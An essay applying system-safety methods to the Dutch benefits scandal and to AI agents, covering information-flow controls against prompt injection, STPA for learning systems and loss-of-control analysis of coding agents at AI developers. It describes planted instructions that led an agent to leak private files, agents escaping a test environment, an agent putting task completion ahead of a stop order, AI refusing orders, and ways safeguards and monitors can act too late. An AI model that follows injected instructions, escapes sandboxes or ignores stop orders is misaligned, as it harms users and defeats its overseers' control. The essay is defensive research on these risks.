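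News of fraud reached parliament quickly through the press, but officials' warnings about the system did not get as far. Enbergs writes that several people raised concerns well before the scandal became public, and that decision makers avoided the subject because nobody wanted to be responsible for it. Dobbe, quoted in TU Delft's *A safe and just algorithm*, describes a culture of fear and blame at the tax administration. The government could learn about fraud much more easily than about harm to families, and it tightened its controls accordingly.

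### What the model contributed

The risk models influenced who was checked, and the law determined how much a mistake cost. In a hypothetical case, a family receives €10,000 but is entitled to €9,500. Its chance of being checked is 5 percent if selection is even-handed, and a model that uses nationality raises this to 10 percent.

| Expected repayment demand (invented figures) | Even-handed selection | Selection using nationality |
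|---|---|---|
| Family repays the excess | €25 | €50 |
| Family repays everything | €500 | €1,000 |

Removing nationality from the model halves the burden on the families it singled out, while changing the repayment rule cuts the burden on every family by 95 percent. If the office had used a perfectly fair model and kept the old rule, it would not have singled out foreigners, but it would still have ruined people over small errors.

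But these figures leave out part of the harm. A state that checks people because of their nationality wrongs them even if they owe nothing. An analyst who counted only euros would give the model a minor role, but counting discrimination as a loss in its own right would make that role larger. Under either approach, the model is not responsible for the monitoring list or the misread checkbox, which came from the way the office organised its work.

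### Dobbe's lessons for AI

Dobbe trained as a control engineer. His work informed the creation of the Dutch algorithm watchdog, according to the biographical note in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). His 2022 chapter applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, including the difference between reliability and safety and the way blame prevents learning.

In one of Dobbe's examples, engineers remove measurable bias from a model that predicts crime, but police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily still make more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next model. Training also usually optimises a single objective, which can lump together many different dangerous situations that nobody has spelled out. Dobbe advises designers to assume that the model will make errors and to build safeguards around it. He warns that "human oversight" can become rubber-stamping,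 with an official taking the blame for a system they barely control. He also wants hazard analysis to include the cloud platforms and vendors that public bodies depend on, because a contract can make a safety requirement impossible to meet.

He then applies Leveson's four conditions for control to the benefits system. It lacked safeguards (the goal condition), informed decisions about families (action), used illegitimate inputs (observation), and did not account for the consequences for those families (model). He argues that designers would naturally have identified the hazards if the model of the process had covered those consequences.

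This analysis attributes too much to missing knowledge. The nationality records may have been entirely accurate. Using them was wrong because it crossed a legal and moral limit, and such limits are part of the goal. At least one person near the top also seems to have understood the consequences. According to Enbergs, Frans Weekers, then state secretary for finance, reportedly warned parliament that the good would suffer with the bad, before giving in to its demands for stricter checks. If he gave that warning, the people setting the goal had the right process model and accepted the harm.

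### What Dutch professionals say

Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues including Dobbe interviewed twelve professionals at ten Dutch government organisations for *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024). Half worked at organisations that use machine learning and half at agencies that supervise it. The researchers asked broad questions about risks and how to reduce them, which required no knowledge of system safety. Two coders then sorted the answers, starting from a list of codes based on Leveson's concepts.

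The answers fell into five groups: complicated organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and complex systems. Two supervisors described a citizen who kept receiving wrong decisions until all the organisations involved met and discovered that one had misinterpreted another's data. Others complained that checklists stop people thinking, and that organisations hide mistakes for fear of a political reaction.

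One data scientist pointed out that nobody can test an algorithm for sexism without data on gender. The same is true of testing for discrimination by nationality. The tax administration no longer processes second nationalities, and it uses first nationality only where necessary and legally permitted. This enforces the constraint on the input but removes information an auditor would need to check whether another input, such as a postcode, was acting as a proxy for nationality.

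Delfos and colleagues also found four ideas from system safety that nobody raised: explicit safety goals and constraints, the inclusion of wider causes in design, a worked-out control structure, and drift toward higher risk. The first matters most for the benefits case, because an official can't enforce a limit that nobody has stated.

The study describes what professionals worry about better than it supports systems theory. The researchers call their approach abductive, meaning that they look for a theory that would explain what they observe. But they took their codes from systems theory, so many answers were likely to fit it. They also treated ideas missing from the interviews as gaps in the professionals' thinking, not as evidence against the theory. Someone who doesn't mention drift in answer to a broad question may still know about it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't show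 that systems theory is the best or only way to look at these systems.

### Who decides which losses count

Before an STPA can start, somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are. Suppose that at the height of the concern about fraud, a minister had ordered an STPA with one loss, "public money goes to fraudsters". The analyst would have listed "a case worker leaves a suspect off the monitoring list" as an unsafe control action. If the loss had been "the state punishes an innocent family", the unsafe control action would have been "a case worker lists a family on an unverified signal". The method works equally well for either loss, and both reports would look equally technical. Critics can fairly say that the political decision is made before the engineering starts, and that the engineering makes it look neutral.

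Dobbe partly agrees. He writes that system safety methods will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and he wants vulnerable people to have a say in the design of the system and its controls.

Enbergs's thesis shows how this can happen even when the analyst is sympathetic. The losses he identifies include mistreatment of citizens, administrative exclusion and the system's failure to serve its purpose, but he says that judging this purpose is outside the scope of his STPA. He recognises that full repayment contributed to the harm, yet he takes policy as given. His remedies include audits, red teams and monitoring of design assumptions, none of which would have changed the repayment rule.

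STAMP doesn't require a boundary that leaves out the law, since Leveson puts the legislature at the top of the control structure. Such a boundary makes sense for a designer who can't change the law. But whoever orders an analysis can draw the boundary to exclude their own decisions, and a ministry has a strong incentive to do so. Laws are also easier to change than environmental conditions such as the weather. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a separate Dutch fraud detection system, and the legislation behind it were unlawful.

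The reply to the critics is that people can challenge a written list. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) applied STPA to the Dutch agencies that pay unemployment benefits and state pensions, among others. Its list includes both "citizen unjustly uses benefits" and unjust or disproportionate investigations. A reader can see that preventing one may cause more of the other, and can ask how the agencies intend to choose between them.

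Critics have no such opportunity when requirements are unwritten. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) followed a public-sector machine learning project for 15 months and concluded that the project had requirements but nobody had recorded them. These requirements still governed the system, but outsiders had no text to object to.

Segeren and colleagues identified losses and hazards but left out specific constraints, partly because these were difficult to formulate for such a broad system. Almost anyone can accept both losses on the list, but the disagreement becomes concrete when a constraint has to specify how much evidence justifies an investigation. The researchers recommend studying the interests, values and powers of everyone involved before starting the STPA. This makes the conflict easier to understand but doesn't settle it.

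The reply is stronger than the objection on the use of nationality. Dutch law already prohibited this kind of discrimination, so an analyst would have been enforcing a public decision rather than making a private one. The misread checkbox was even less political, because a collection agency had misunderstood a form, and no policy on fraud depends on such a mistake.

The critics are right about repayments. The rule was already in writing, the highest administrative court had approved it, and anyone could have disputed it. Writing the loss down would have helped only if someone with the power to change the rule had been required to respond. In *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing (2026) argues that such systems need to allow "meaningful contestation" and draw on the experience of the people they affect. In STAMP's terms, the families need a feedback channel to the people who choose the constraints,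 as well as a way to appeal to those who apply them.

The Netherlands has built only part of this. It made AP its algorithm watchdog, but Delfos and colleagues note that parliament did not extend AP's legal mandate. Segeren and colleagues found that AP had no formal powers in its coordinating role at the time of their study.

### Compensation

The government has since faced the same choice between two kinds of loss when paying compensation. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance. Parents it recognised as victims received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average. A high minimum payment lets the government compensate people without a long dispute over evidence, but it risks giving some of them more than they lost.

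Families with further damage had to wait longer. In November 2025 a member of parliament said thousands of victims were still waiting (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2025). By March 2026 the government was offering settlement agreements and setting up individual calculations for complicated cases (Dutch Ministry of Finance, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). In July the ministry told parliament that the operation was moving toward completion. It was also answering questions about a new Council of State ruling and newspaper reports that some parents may have received too much.

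## Enforcing limits on an AI agent that uses software tools

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as a web search, a database or an email account. The agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which is all the text it is given as input, and writes either an answer or a request to call a tool. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again before choosing the next step.

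In STAMP's terms, the model is a controller, its tool calls are control actions and the results are feedback. But feedback and instructions reach the model in the same stream of text. A tank gauge can give a false reading, but a web page can also contain instructions for the model. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Both actions are ordinary work for such an agent, and the harm came from doing one after the other.

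### From a loss to a rule

An agent can leak private information without an attacker, as Doshi and colleagues show with a hypothetical calendar agent. The agent resolves scheduling conflicts with tools that list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at the same time and offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent moves the meeting but reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. All three tools worked, and the user had approved the new time but not the wording of the email.

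Doshi and colleagues use a version of STPA to get from this kind of harm to a rule that a program can check. They list the stakeholders and what each one values, and invert each value to get a loss. Then they ask which behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses are worth addressing, and write a requirement for each of those. The requirements are in ordinary language, which a model might interpret in different ways, so they refine each one into a specification.

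| | The user | Other people at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Behaviour that causes it | An email includes private details | The agent changes an event without telling them |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly notifies everyone else attending |
| Specification | Event details are private to people not attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data private to its recipient | One email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event |
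| Kind of rule | Where data may flow | Order of tool calls |

This shortened STPA has no control structure and doesn't go through the four types of unsafe control action, which would probably have turned up more problems. For example, the agent might send its email too early, or after a change that the calendar rejected, and Bob would then hear about a meeting time that doesn't exist. The second specification defines what must follow a change but not what to do if the change fails.

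The program can enforce a specification by blocking a flow, requiring one, allowing one without asking, or making the user confirm it. Doshi and colleagues want to reserve confirmations for doubtful or high-stakes actions, because people who have to approve every step start approving out of habit. The Tempe operator's attention lapsed for a similar reason.

### Labels on data

The rule about private data relies on information flow control, a technique developed in the 1970s that attaches labels to data and restricts where data with a given label may go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts it with access control, which can only allow or block an agent's use of a tool. Under access control, the calendar agent would either have no email and be unable to tell Bob about the move, or have email and be able to send him anything.

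*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information from one request to the next, labels data by how sensitive it is (confidentiality) and how far to trust it (integrity). The program combines the labels of everything the model has read and compares the result with the tool's rules before each call.

For confidentiality, let *R*(*d*) be the set of people allowed to read a piece of data *d*. Anything the model writes might depend on anything it has read, so its context is open only to people who may read all of it:

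*R*(context) = *R*(*d*₁) ∩ *R*(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*d*ₙ)

An email may go out only if every recipient is in *R*(context). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this kind of rule "permitted flow". In the calendar example, the user and Bob may read the details of their meeting, but only the user may read about the appointment. Once the model has read both, *R*(context) contains only the user, so the program blocks the email to Bob.

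The program doesn't have to understand what the appointment is for. Developers could instead use a second language model to check outgoing emails for sensitive details, but that model would have to recognise from the appointment's title alone that it is sensitive. It might miss this, or block a harmless email.

Integrity works similarly, since a context is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy content. A rule could stop an agent from publishing anything after it reads text from a stranger. In the GitHub case, either kind of label could have prevented the leak, because the files were private and the instructions were untrusted.

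Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that has only a few optional annotations. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to have labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether anyone has verified its output. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the program prompts the user.

### Compliance by the model

A developer could simply tell the model not to disclose private information, or train it not to. This makes violations less frequent, but an agent may take a great many actions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model complies with a rule in 99.5 percent of its actions and that its failures are independent. Over 1,000 actions, the expected number of violations is

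1,000 × 0.005 = 5

and the chance of having none is

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percent. If the model failed a tenth as often, the chance of no violations would still be only 61 percent. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a model that mishandles one situation will probably mishandle similar ones. That makes a spotless record somewhat more likely, but it also makes violations come in clusters. An attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work.

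Doshi and colleagues therefore want a separate program to intercept every tool call before it runs. *APPA* (2026), another design for enforcing flow rules, assumes that an attack, an invented fact or bad reasoning may lead the model to propose any call. The model can affect how much useful work gets done, but it can't grant itself permission. An interlock on a machine similarly holds however careless the operator is.

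*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports the best evidence against the need for such a check. The models it tested resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, even with policy enforcement turned off. Training had made them resistant enough that a check would have had nothing left to block on this benchmark. But a model with the invented failure rate of 0.5 percent would also have a 59 percent chance of resisting 105 independent attacks, so a perfect score doesn't show that the rate is low enough for an agent that takes thousands of actions. The attacks were also a fixed set, and the calendar leak happened without any attack. Developers have good reason to want both training and a check, because the check rarely has to interrupt a model that has been trained to follow the rules reliably.

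### What has been tested

Doshi and colleagues wrote a formal model of the calendar agent, its tools and its labels in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, but they haven't yet built their check. Alloy's analyser searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found none. Harmless sequences, such as moving an event and notifying the participants, remained possible.

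This shows that the rules are consistent and block the leak as defined, provided the labels are right. The demonstration involved no language model or real calendar. Doshi and colleagues plan to build the program that intercepts calls and measure how many risky interactions it covers and how often it bothers users. Until they do, nobody can say whether developers would tolerate the scheme.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) goes further towards working code. It describes a tool in which a language model helps engineers carry out STPA, and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. The developers derived 29 principles from such hazards, 21 for the analysis the tool writes and 8 for the software around the model, and tied them to particular points in the released code. A rule against sending reports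 with open errors is a good candidate for this treatment, since a program can count open errors. Checking whether the report's hazard analysis is any good would be much harder for a program.

### When strict rules block useful work

Enforcing the first specification with the permitted-flow rule can block emails that the second specification requires. Suppose the user has no medical appointment, only separate meetings with Bob and Carol, and neither of them may read about the other's meeting. The agent lists the whole calendar to look for conflicts. Only the user is now permitted to read everything in the agent's context, so the agent can't email Bob or Carol.

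Security researchers call this label creep. Each new piece of data can shrink the set of permitted readers, and nothing the agent reads later can enlarge it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in a simulator by varying the number of agents, how they were connected and which tools each one had. Some features of the layout tracked the loss of useful work, with rank correlations of up to 0.96 (1 is perfect). A better layout therefore helps, but they found that design alone could not fully prevent the loss. Because the agents were simulated, the figures are a better guide to what worsens label creep than to how much work a real office would lose.

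One way to reduce it is to show the model less. A program could hide all other events from the model before the model writes to Bob, or fill in a fixed template with the new time. A related design uses one model to plan the work without ever seeing untrusted data, and a second model, which has no tools, to read that data. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets the second model use tools but restricts which calls it may make once it has read something untrusted.

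Even a template doesn't fully satisfy the first specification. The agent chose 3 pm because of the private appointment, so the new time is, strictly speaking, derived from private data. Someone has to decide that Bob may have it anyway, which security engineers call declassification. The Alloy model allows for this as an explicit step. Every such decision is an exception to the guarantee, and asking the user to make all of them brings back the problem of people approving without reading.

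Finer labels would also help, but a language model mixes everything in its context, so it is hard to tell which event each part of an email came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. The program would then block fewer harmless emails, but the developer would again have to estimate how likely a leak is.

### What the rules leave out

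Suppose the calendar agent moves the meeting to 3 pm and tells Bob it is at 4. The email contains nothing private and goes out directly after the change, so it meets both specifications, but Bob misses the meeting. A program could compare the time in the email with the calendar, but only if somebody had anticipated this mistake. No rule about data flow would stop the agent from moving a meeting that mattered or writing something insulting. Such rules also can't prevent most bad advice, unfair decisions and false statements, because the harm lies in the content rather than in where it is sent.

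*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) criticises rules derived from STPA because they require someone to list the hazards at design time. It proposes checking each proposed action against the current state of the system before anything changes. That would catch an action that has become unsafe, such as a change to an event that someone has since cancelled. But somebody has to write the policy for this check too, and they can't include a hazard they never considered.

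Foreseeing hazards takes time and skill. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends that AI companies with no structured method start with a small trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat. An experienced safety engineer could learn enough STPA for this in a few weeks. The company could then judge from the results whether a wider analysis would be worthwhile.

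Labels also take work, and the check depends on their being accurate. If the calendar marks the medical appointment as public, the program will let it through every time. Richer rules make this worse in one respect because, as *SPA* points out, the guarantee then depends on whether someone has written each tool's policy correctly and completely. *APPA* lets developers add labels gradually and still use unlabelled tools, but its guarantee excludes tools that malfunction and information that leaks through the timing of actions. Labels can also go out of date, as the drug code did in the veterans' hospitals. If a supplier renames the label "private" and the policy allows any label it doesn't recognise, the check stops working without producing an error message.

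A wrong label is at least easier to find than a bad tendency in a model, because an engineer can list every label and correct the wrong ones before the agent runs. This requires someone in the organisation to own the labels and have time to maintain them.

The check also covers only the actions that pass through it. An agent that gets out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, has found a route that the check doesn't cover. Doshi and colleagues focus on agents built for a narrow task. They think these agents are more feasible to secure, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. They add that some high-stakes work may call for very little autonomy, or for no agent.

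### STPA for systems that learn

Several groups have changed STPA so that analysts can find more of the hazards in machine learning. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried the standard method on a system that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, one that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and one that generates images that film-makers use for storyboards. They turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE.

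PHASE changes the first step most, adding losses such as privacy, diversity and creativity to the usual deaths and injuries. It also includes the way people develop and use a model within the system's boundary, because developers control the data and the design but have little direct control over what the model learns. A part's role in the control structure can change. For example, a sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software becomes a controller of the doctors.

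The third step needed little change. The analysis of the storyboard system found 47 unsafe control actions: 22 in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the models and 9 in using the product. Many came from poor coordination between the team that built the product and the team responsible for its safety. In one scenario, the safety team has no time to set new thresholds for the filters that block harmful images, so the product is released with thresholds meant for a different use. Testing the image model on its own wouldn't reveal this problem.

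For the last step, Rismani and colleagues add loss scenarios in which retraining or an update changes a model's abilities but the safeguards don't change to match. They call this class unique to AI, which is a little too strong, since pacemakers also became dangerous in new ways when doctors began implanting them in children. But retraining can change a model's behaviour without anyone changing its specification, so this class deserves its own entry.

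The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Rismani and colleagues then tried the guideline on students in a graduate ethics course and in workshops, and used the feedback to improve it. These trials are some evidence that people can follow PHASE, but they don't show that people find more hazards with it than with another method. None of the three systems was a tool-using agent. Rismani and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the analyst, and suggest that several people analyse the same system and compare their lists.

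In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier adaptations of STPA and proposed DeepSTPA, which they demonstrated on an automatic emergency brake. DeepSTPA extends the control loops to cover how developers collect data and train the model. It also assigns functions to individual layers of the neural network, so that analysts can look for the source of an error there. In the Uber crash, this would have pointed analysts to the classifier that kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg, though the rules that acted on its labels were easier to examine.

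Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, is harder to analyse. A single network may turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, so an analyst has no separate parts to draw. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, replace the control structure with the phases of a mission, such as take-off, avoiding obstacles and landing. They test each phase under worsening conditions and look for loss scenarios in the recorded flights.

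The researchers tested this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 25 cm from any obstacle. In still air, it got past a single tree every time and past a cluster of three trees 90 percent of the time. With one tree and wind, its success rate was 95 percent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9, and 40 percent at 18. The researchers then added wind and a penalty for flying too close to the training, but they left the results of retraining to later work, so the half of the method meant to make the drone safer remains untested.

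Senczyszyn and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the original drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, as long as the obstacles resemble those in training. Even in still air, the drone came closer than 25 cm to the tree, which breaks their first safety constraint. A success rate of 95 percent also means that one attempt in 20 fails. They acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee and that a real forest may contain hazards the simulator lacks.

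A wind limit is still a useful result because a program outside the network can enforce it. The program could use a wind gauge at the launch pad to keep the drone on the ground, whatever the network has learned, although the wind may rise after take-off. Someone would also have to choose a limit that the tests support, maintain the gauge and have the authority to cancel a delivery. An analyst would normally assign those duties in the control structure, the step that RL-STPA replaces.

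## Coding agents inside a frontier AI developer

Companies that develop the most capable AI models also use them to write their own software. A coding agent at such a company may work on the code that trains and tests the next model, or on the software that monitors agents. A mistake in this code can weaken the controls that would have caught later mistakes.

The investigators of the Tempe crash had the car's records, and the MIT team could interview hospital staff, but outsiders analysing an AI developer have little more than what the company publishes. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tested how much they could learn from published documents. They used documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with laws and research on controlling AI, to model a generic developer rather than any particular company.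 They then applied three methods to the model.

Carlucci and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. The term often means something more dramatic, an AI that escapes and can't be recaptured. Under Carlucci and colleagues' definition, a company has lost control if it discovers dangerous changes too late to prevent serious harm, even if its stop button always works.

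The generic developer logs what its agents do, and AI monitors read the logs. People review an agent's code before it enters the company's main shared codebase. Some agents run in sandboxes, which limit what they can reach. The analysts wanted to know how the company could lose control despite these precautions.

The six losses that Carlucci and colleagues list are all losses to the company: intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over code and infrastructure. The list leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. They treat society as a separate stakeholder one level up, because mixing the levels would blur the system's boundary. This keeps the diagram manageable, but if an agent damages another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the harm counts only through its effect on the developer's reputation,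 revenue or legal position.

### Safety frameworks as control structures

Each of the three companies publishes a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks also mention who decides what, so they contain parts of a control structure. Carlucci and colleagues assembled these parts using STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method from a 2015 MIT thesis by C. H. Fleming.

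Engineers use STECA before a design exists, when they have only a "concept of operations", a general description of how people will run the system. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI developers don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the frameworks, the companies' reports on their models, and legislation. When the team couldn't tell from these sources who governed something, it recorded a gap instead of guessing.

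The resulting structure has 15 controllers: five AI models, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. Its 21 rows each list a controller, an action, the process it acts on and the feedback. Five of them, simplified, look like this:

| Controller | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI monitor | Flags worrying behaviour by agents | The full record of the agent's session |
| Human audit team | Reviews a minority of the flagged cases | Cases that a second AI passes on, after about 30 minutes |
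| Executive safety officer | Allows temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | None stated |
| Nobody named | Maintains the rules on what the model may access | None stated |
| Nobody named | Pauses or restricts a model if confidence in it drops | None stated |

The team found about 50 gaps. Companies describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, so the gaps there mostly concern whether a control is fast enough or has enough staff. At higher levels of control, whole parts of the control loop are missing.

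Four actions have no named controller: maintaining the access rules, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The team says California law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, so outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them.

Another group of gaps concerns who maintains the rules. The documents describe access controls, a list of commands the agent may run without asking, automated tests of security-related code, and sandboxes. Each enforces a policy, but the documents don't identify who writes or updates it. Code reviewers can reject a bad change, but they look at one change at a time. Many small exceptions, each with a good reason, could add up to far more access than anyone would have approved at once. The veterans' hospitals had a similar gap with their clinical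 rules, but staff there confirmed that nobody owned them.

The last pattern is an imbalance of authority. The safety officer can widen a model's use before the audit is complete, and Carlucci and colleagues found no one with matching authority to narrow it. Their own table partly contradicts this, since another row has the same officer deciding whether to "authorise or restrict" how widely the company deploys a model. However, no one has the authority to withdraw a model already in use. This gap is narrower than the one they claim but still serious, because in an emergency the company would first have to work out who can withdraw the model.

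Carlucci and colleagues don't conclude that these controllers are missing inside the companies, because an outsider can't tell whether an owner doesn't exist or just hasn't been disclosed. Combining several companies' documents may also hide gaps, since if one company names a safety officer, the generic developer is treated as having one. The team designed a second pass to compare the requirements with research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, but reports findings only from the first. The 50 gaps are therefore best read as questions for the developers.

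### Stopping an agent too late

For the STPA, the team reduced the structure to three controllers. A software engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. A safety and security team can also stop the agent, or replace its output with a more trusted model's. The third controller is the agent, which writes code and runs commands. The controlled process is the codebase.

These seven actions yielded 22 unsafe control actions. In the one that Carlucci and colleagues examine most closely, the safety team stops an agent after it has already produced harmful output. The team has recognised the danger and chosen the right action, and the command works. Their scenarios include four ways for this to happen:

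- The company's procedure for approving the stop takes too long.
- The warning waits in a queue or gets lost on its way to the team.
- The warning reaches the team among so much routine data that nobody notices it in time.
- Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output and passed it on.

The delay condition from the storage tank, *D* < *M* / *r*, can make "too late" more precise. Carlucci and colleagues take the 30-minute lag from OpenAI's description of how it monitors its own coding agents. Suppose, with invented figures for the rest, that an agent makes one change a minute to a shared system, and that engineers can cleanly reverse up to 20 changes before other systems come to depend on them. The company then has 20 minutes. After the 30-minute lag, the safety team needs 10 minutes to decide and 1 minute to stop the agent, so the total delay is

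*D* = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 minutes

and the stop comes 21 minutes too late. A monitor that recognised danger more accurately would make no difference to this. If the agent made one change every three minutes, the company would have 60 minutes, which is enough. The team's constraints for this hazard include slowing the agent down in this way, or holding its output back until the monitoring has caught up.

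The lag matters most for commands the agent can run without asking, because code that waits for human review is already held back. For its most autonomous agents, the generic developer also has either sandboxes or automated classifiers that can block an action before it happens. According to the team's concept of operations, nobody has evaluated these safeguards against the developer's own list of ways things could go wrong.

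The delay could also be much longer than 41 minutes. In the concept of operations, the 30 minutes start when an interaction ends, and some agents work for hours or a whole day. If an eight-hour run counts as one interaction, a harmful change in the first minute could have effects for 521 minutes. To stay within the margin of 20 changes, the agent could make only about one change every 26 minutes. A company that wants to use agents for long tasks therefore needs to check their work during the task.

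Carlucci and colleagues word their constraint less carefully. They require the delay to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. The delay should instead be shorter than the time until the margin runs out, and calculating that time requires knowing how many changes the company can reverse. Engineers could find out by practising reversals on a copy of the system.

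The team also links the late stop to the hazard of safeguards that don't match the model's abilities, although its list has a separate hazard for agents that act faster than people can intervene. The column for actions that stop too soon or go on too long is empty for all seven actions. One possible entry is that the safety team switches back from the trusted model to the agent before anyone knows what went wrong.

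A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios for this analysis, and a second instance of the model sorted them into 35 types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that relying on the model may have skewed what they considered, and they present the scenarios as candidates rather than a complete list.

### Causes of lost control around the loop

Analysts who don't want to depend on a language model for ideas could start from a catalogue. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists ways an advanced AI could cause trouble at each point in the control loop, for systems in which people control a process that includes an AI. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

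| Part of the loop | A cause that Barrett and colleagues list | Example with coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's way of choosing actions | People depend on the AI too much to switch it off | Stopping the agents would delay a product, so managers wait |
| The controller's way of choosing actions | People relax the limits after a period without accidents | Managers cut the number of reviews because the last thousand found nothing |
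| The controller's process model | People underestimate what the AI can do | The safety team keeps safeguards designed for an older model |
| The controlled process | The AI ranks its goals differently from what its designers intended | The agent puts finishing the task ahead of an order to stop |
| Sensors, actuators and delays | Feedback is missing, wrong or late | The audit team sees a case after the new code is in use |

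The entry about dependence is a useful addition to the usual list of missing information and faulty commands. Managers who depend too heavily on an agent to stop it may still have an accurate process model and a working stop button. A fallback that let the work continue without the agent might help them, but better monitoring wouldn't.

In another scenario, the AI disobeys because it has correctly seen that obeying would cause a hazard, much as a good operator may ignore a bad procedure. The people in charge may not be able to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one in the time they have. Barrett and colleagues list both kinds of refusal among the paths to lost control. This is reasonable, since a controller can't rely on a system that obeys only when it agrees.

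Barrett and colleagues say the catalogue covers only a human controller and a system already in operation. It leaves out several interacting agents, AI that changes its own training or design, controllers that combine people and AI, and systems without a single controller. It also leaves out management, regulators and malicious people. They do not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend, or to decide whether anyone should build more capable systems. They leave open whether the approach would work at all for an AI far more capable than people.

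These exclusions cover much of what is distinctive about an AI developer. A third of the controllers in Carlucci and colleagues' model are themselves AI models, and agents there may change the code that trains their successors. The catalogue does fit the loop between one engineer and one agent. Barrett and colleagues tried the catalogue on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found it easy to apply, but they didn't compare it with another method.

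### Ordinary variation that adds up

Even if every control action is safe, the work around it varies from day to day. People write vague instructions when they are busy, and reviewers are less thorough on Friday afternoons. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how such variations combine. The name refers to resonance in physics, in which small, well-timed pushes build up a large swing.

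A FRAM analyst lists the activities, called functions, that make up the work. For each function, the analyst can record its input, its output, the conditions it needs before it starts, the resources it uses, whatever regulates it, and its time limits. If the output of one function appears among these entries for another, the two are coupled, and variation can pass between them. Carlucci and colleagues use six functions:

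- A developer gives the agent a task, watches its work and submits the result.
- The agent writes code and runs it.
- Automated tests and human reviewers decide whether the code joins the codebase.
- Monitors score the agent's sessions for risk.
- Platform engineers supply computers, networks and logging.
- Safety staff, security staff and managers set the rules and permissions.

FRAM normally assumes that a machine's output varies little. The team had to drop that assumption for the agent, whose output varies as much as a person's but is produced at a machine's speed.

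In the diagram of the couplings, the people who set the rules affect the developer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors all at once, so a change in their attitude reaches every safeguard. The monitors' risk score is supposed to inform the review, but it may arrive after the reviewers have accepted the code. Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns from couplings like these.

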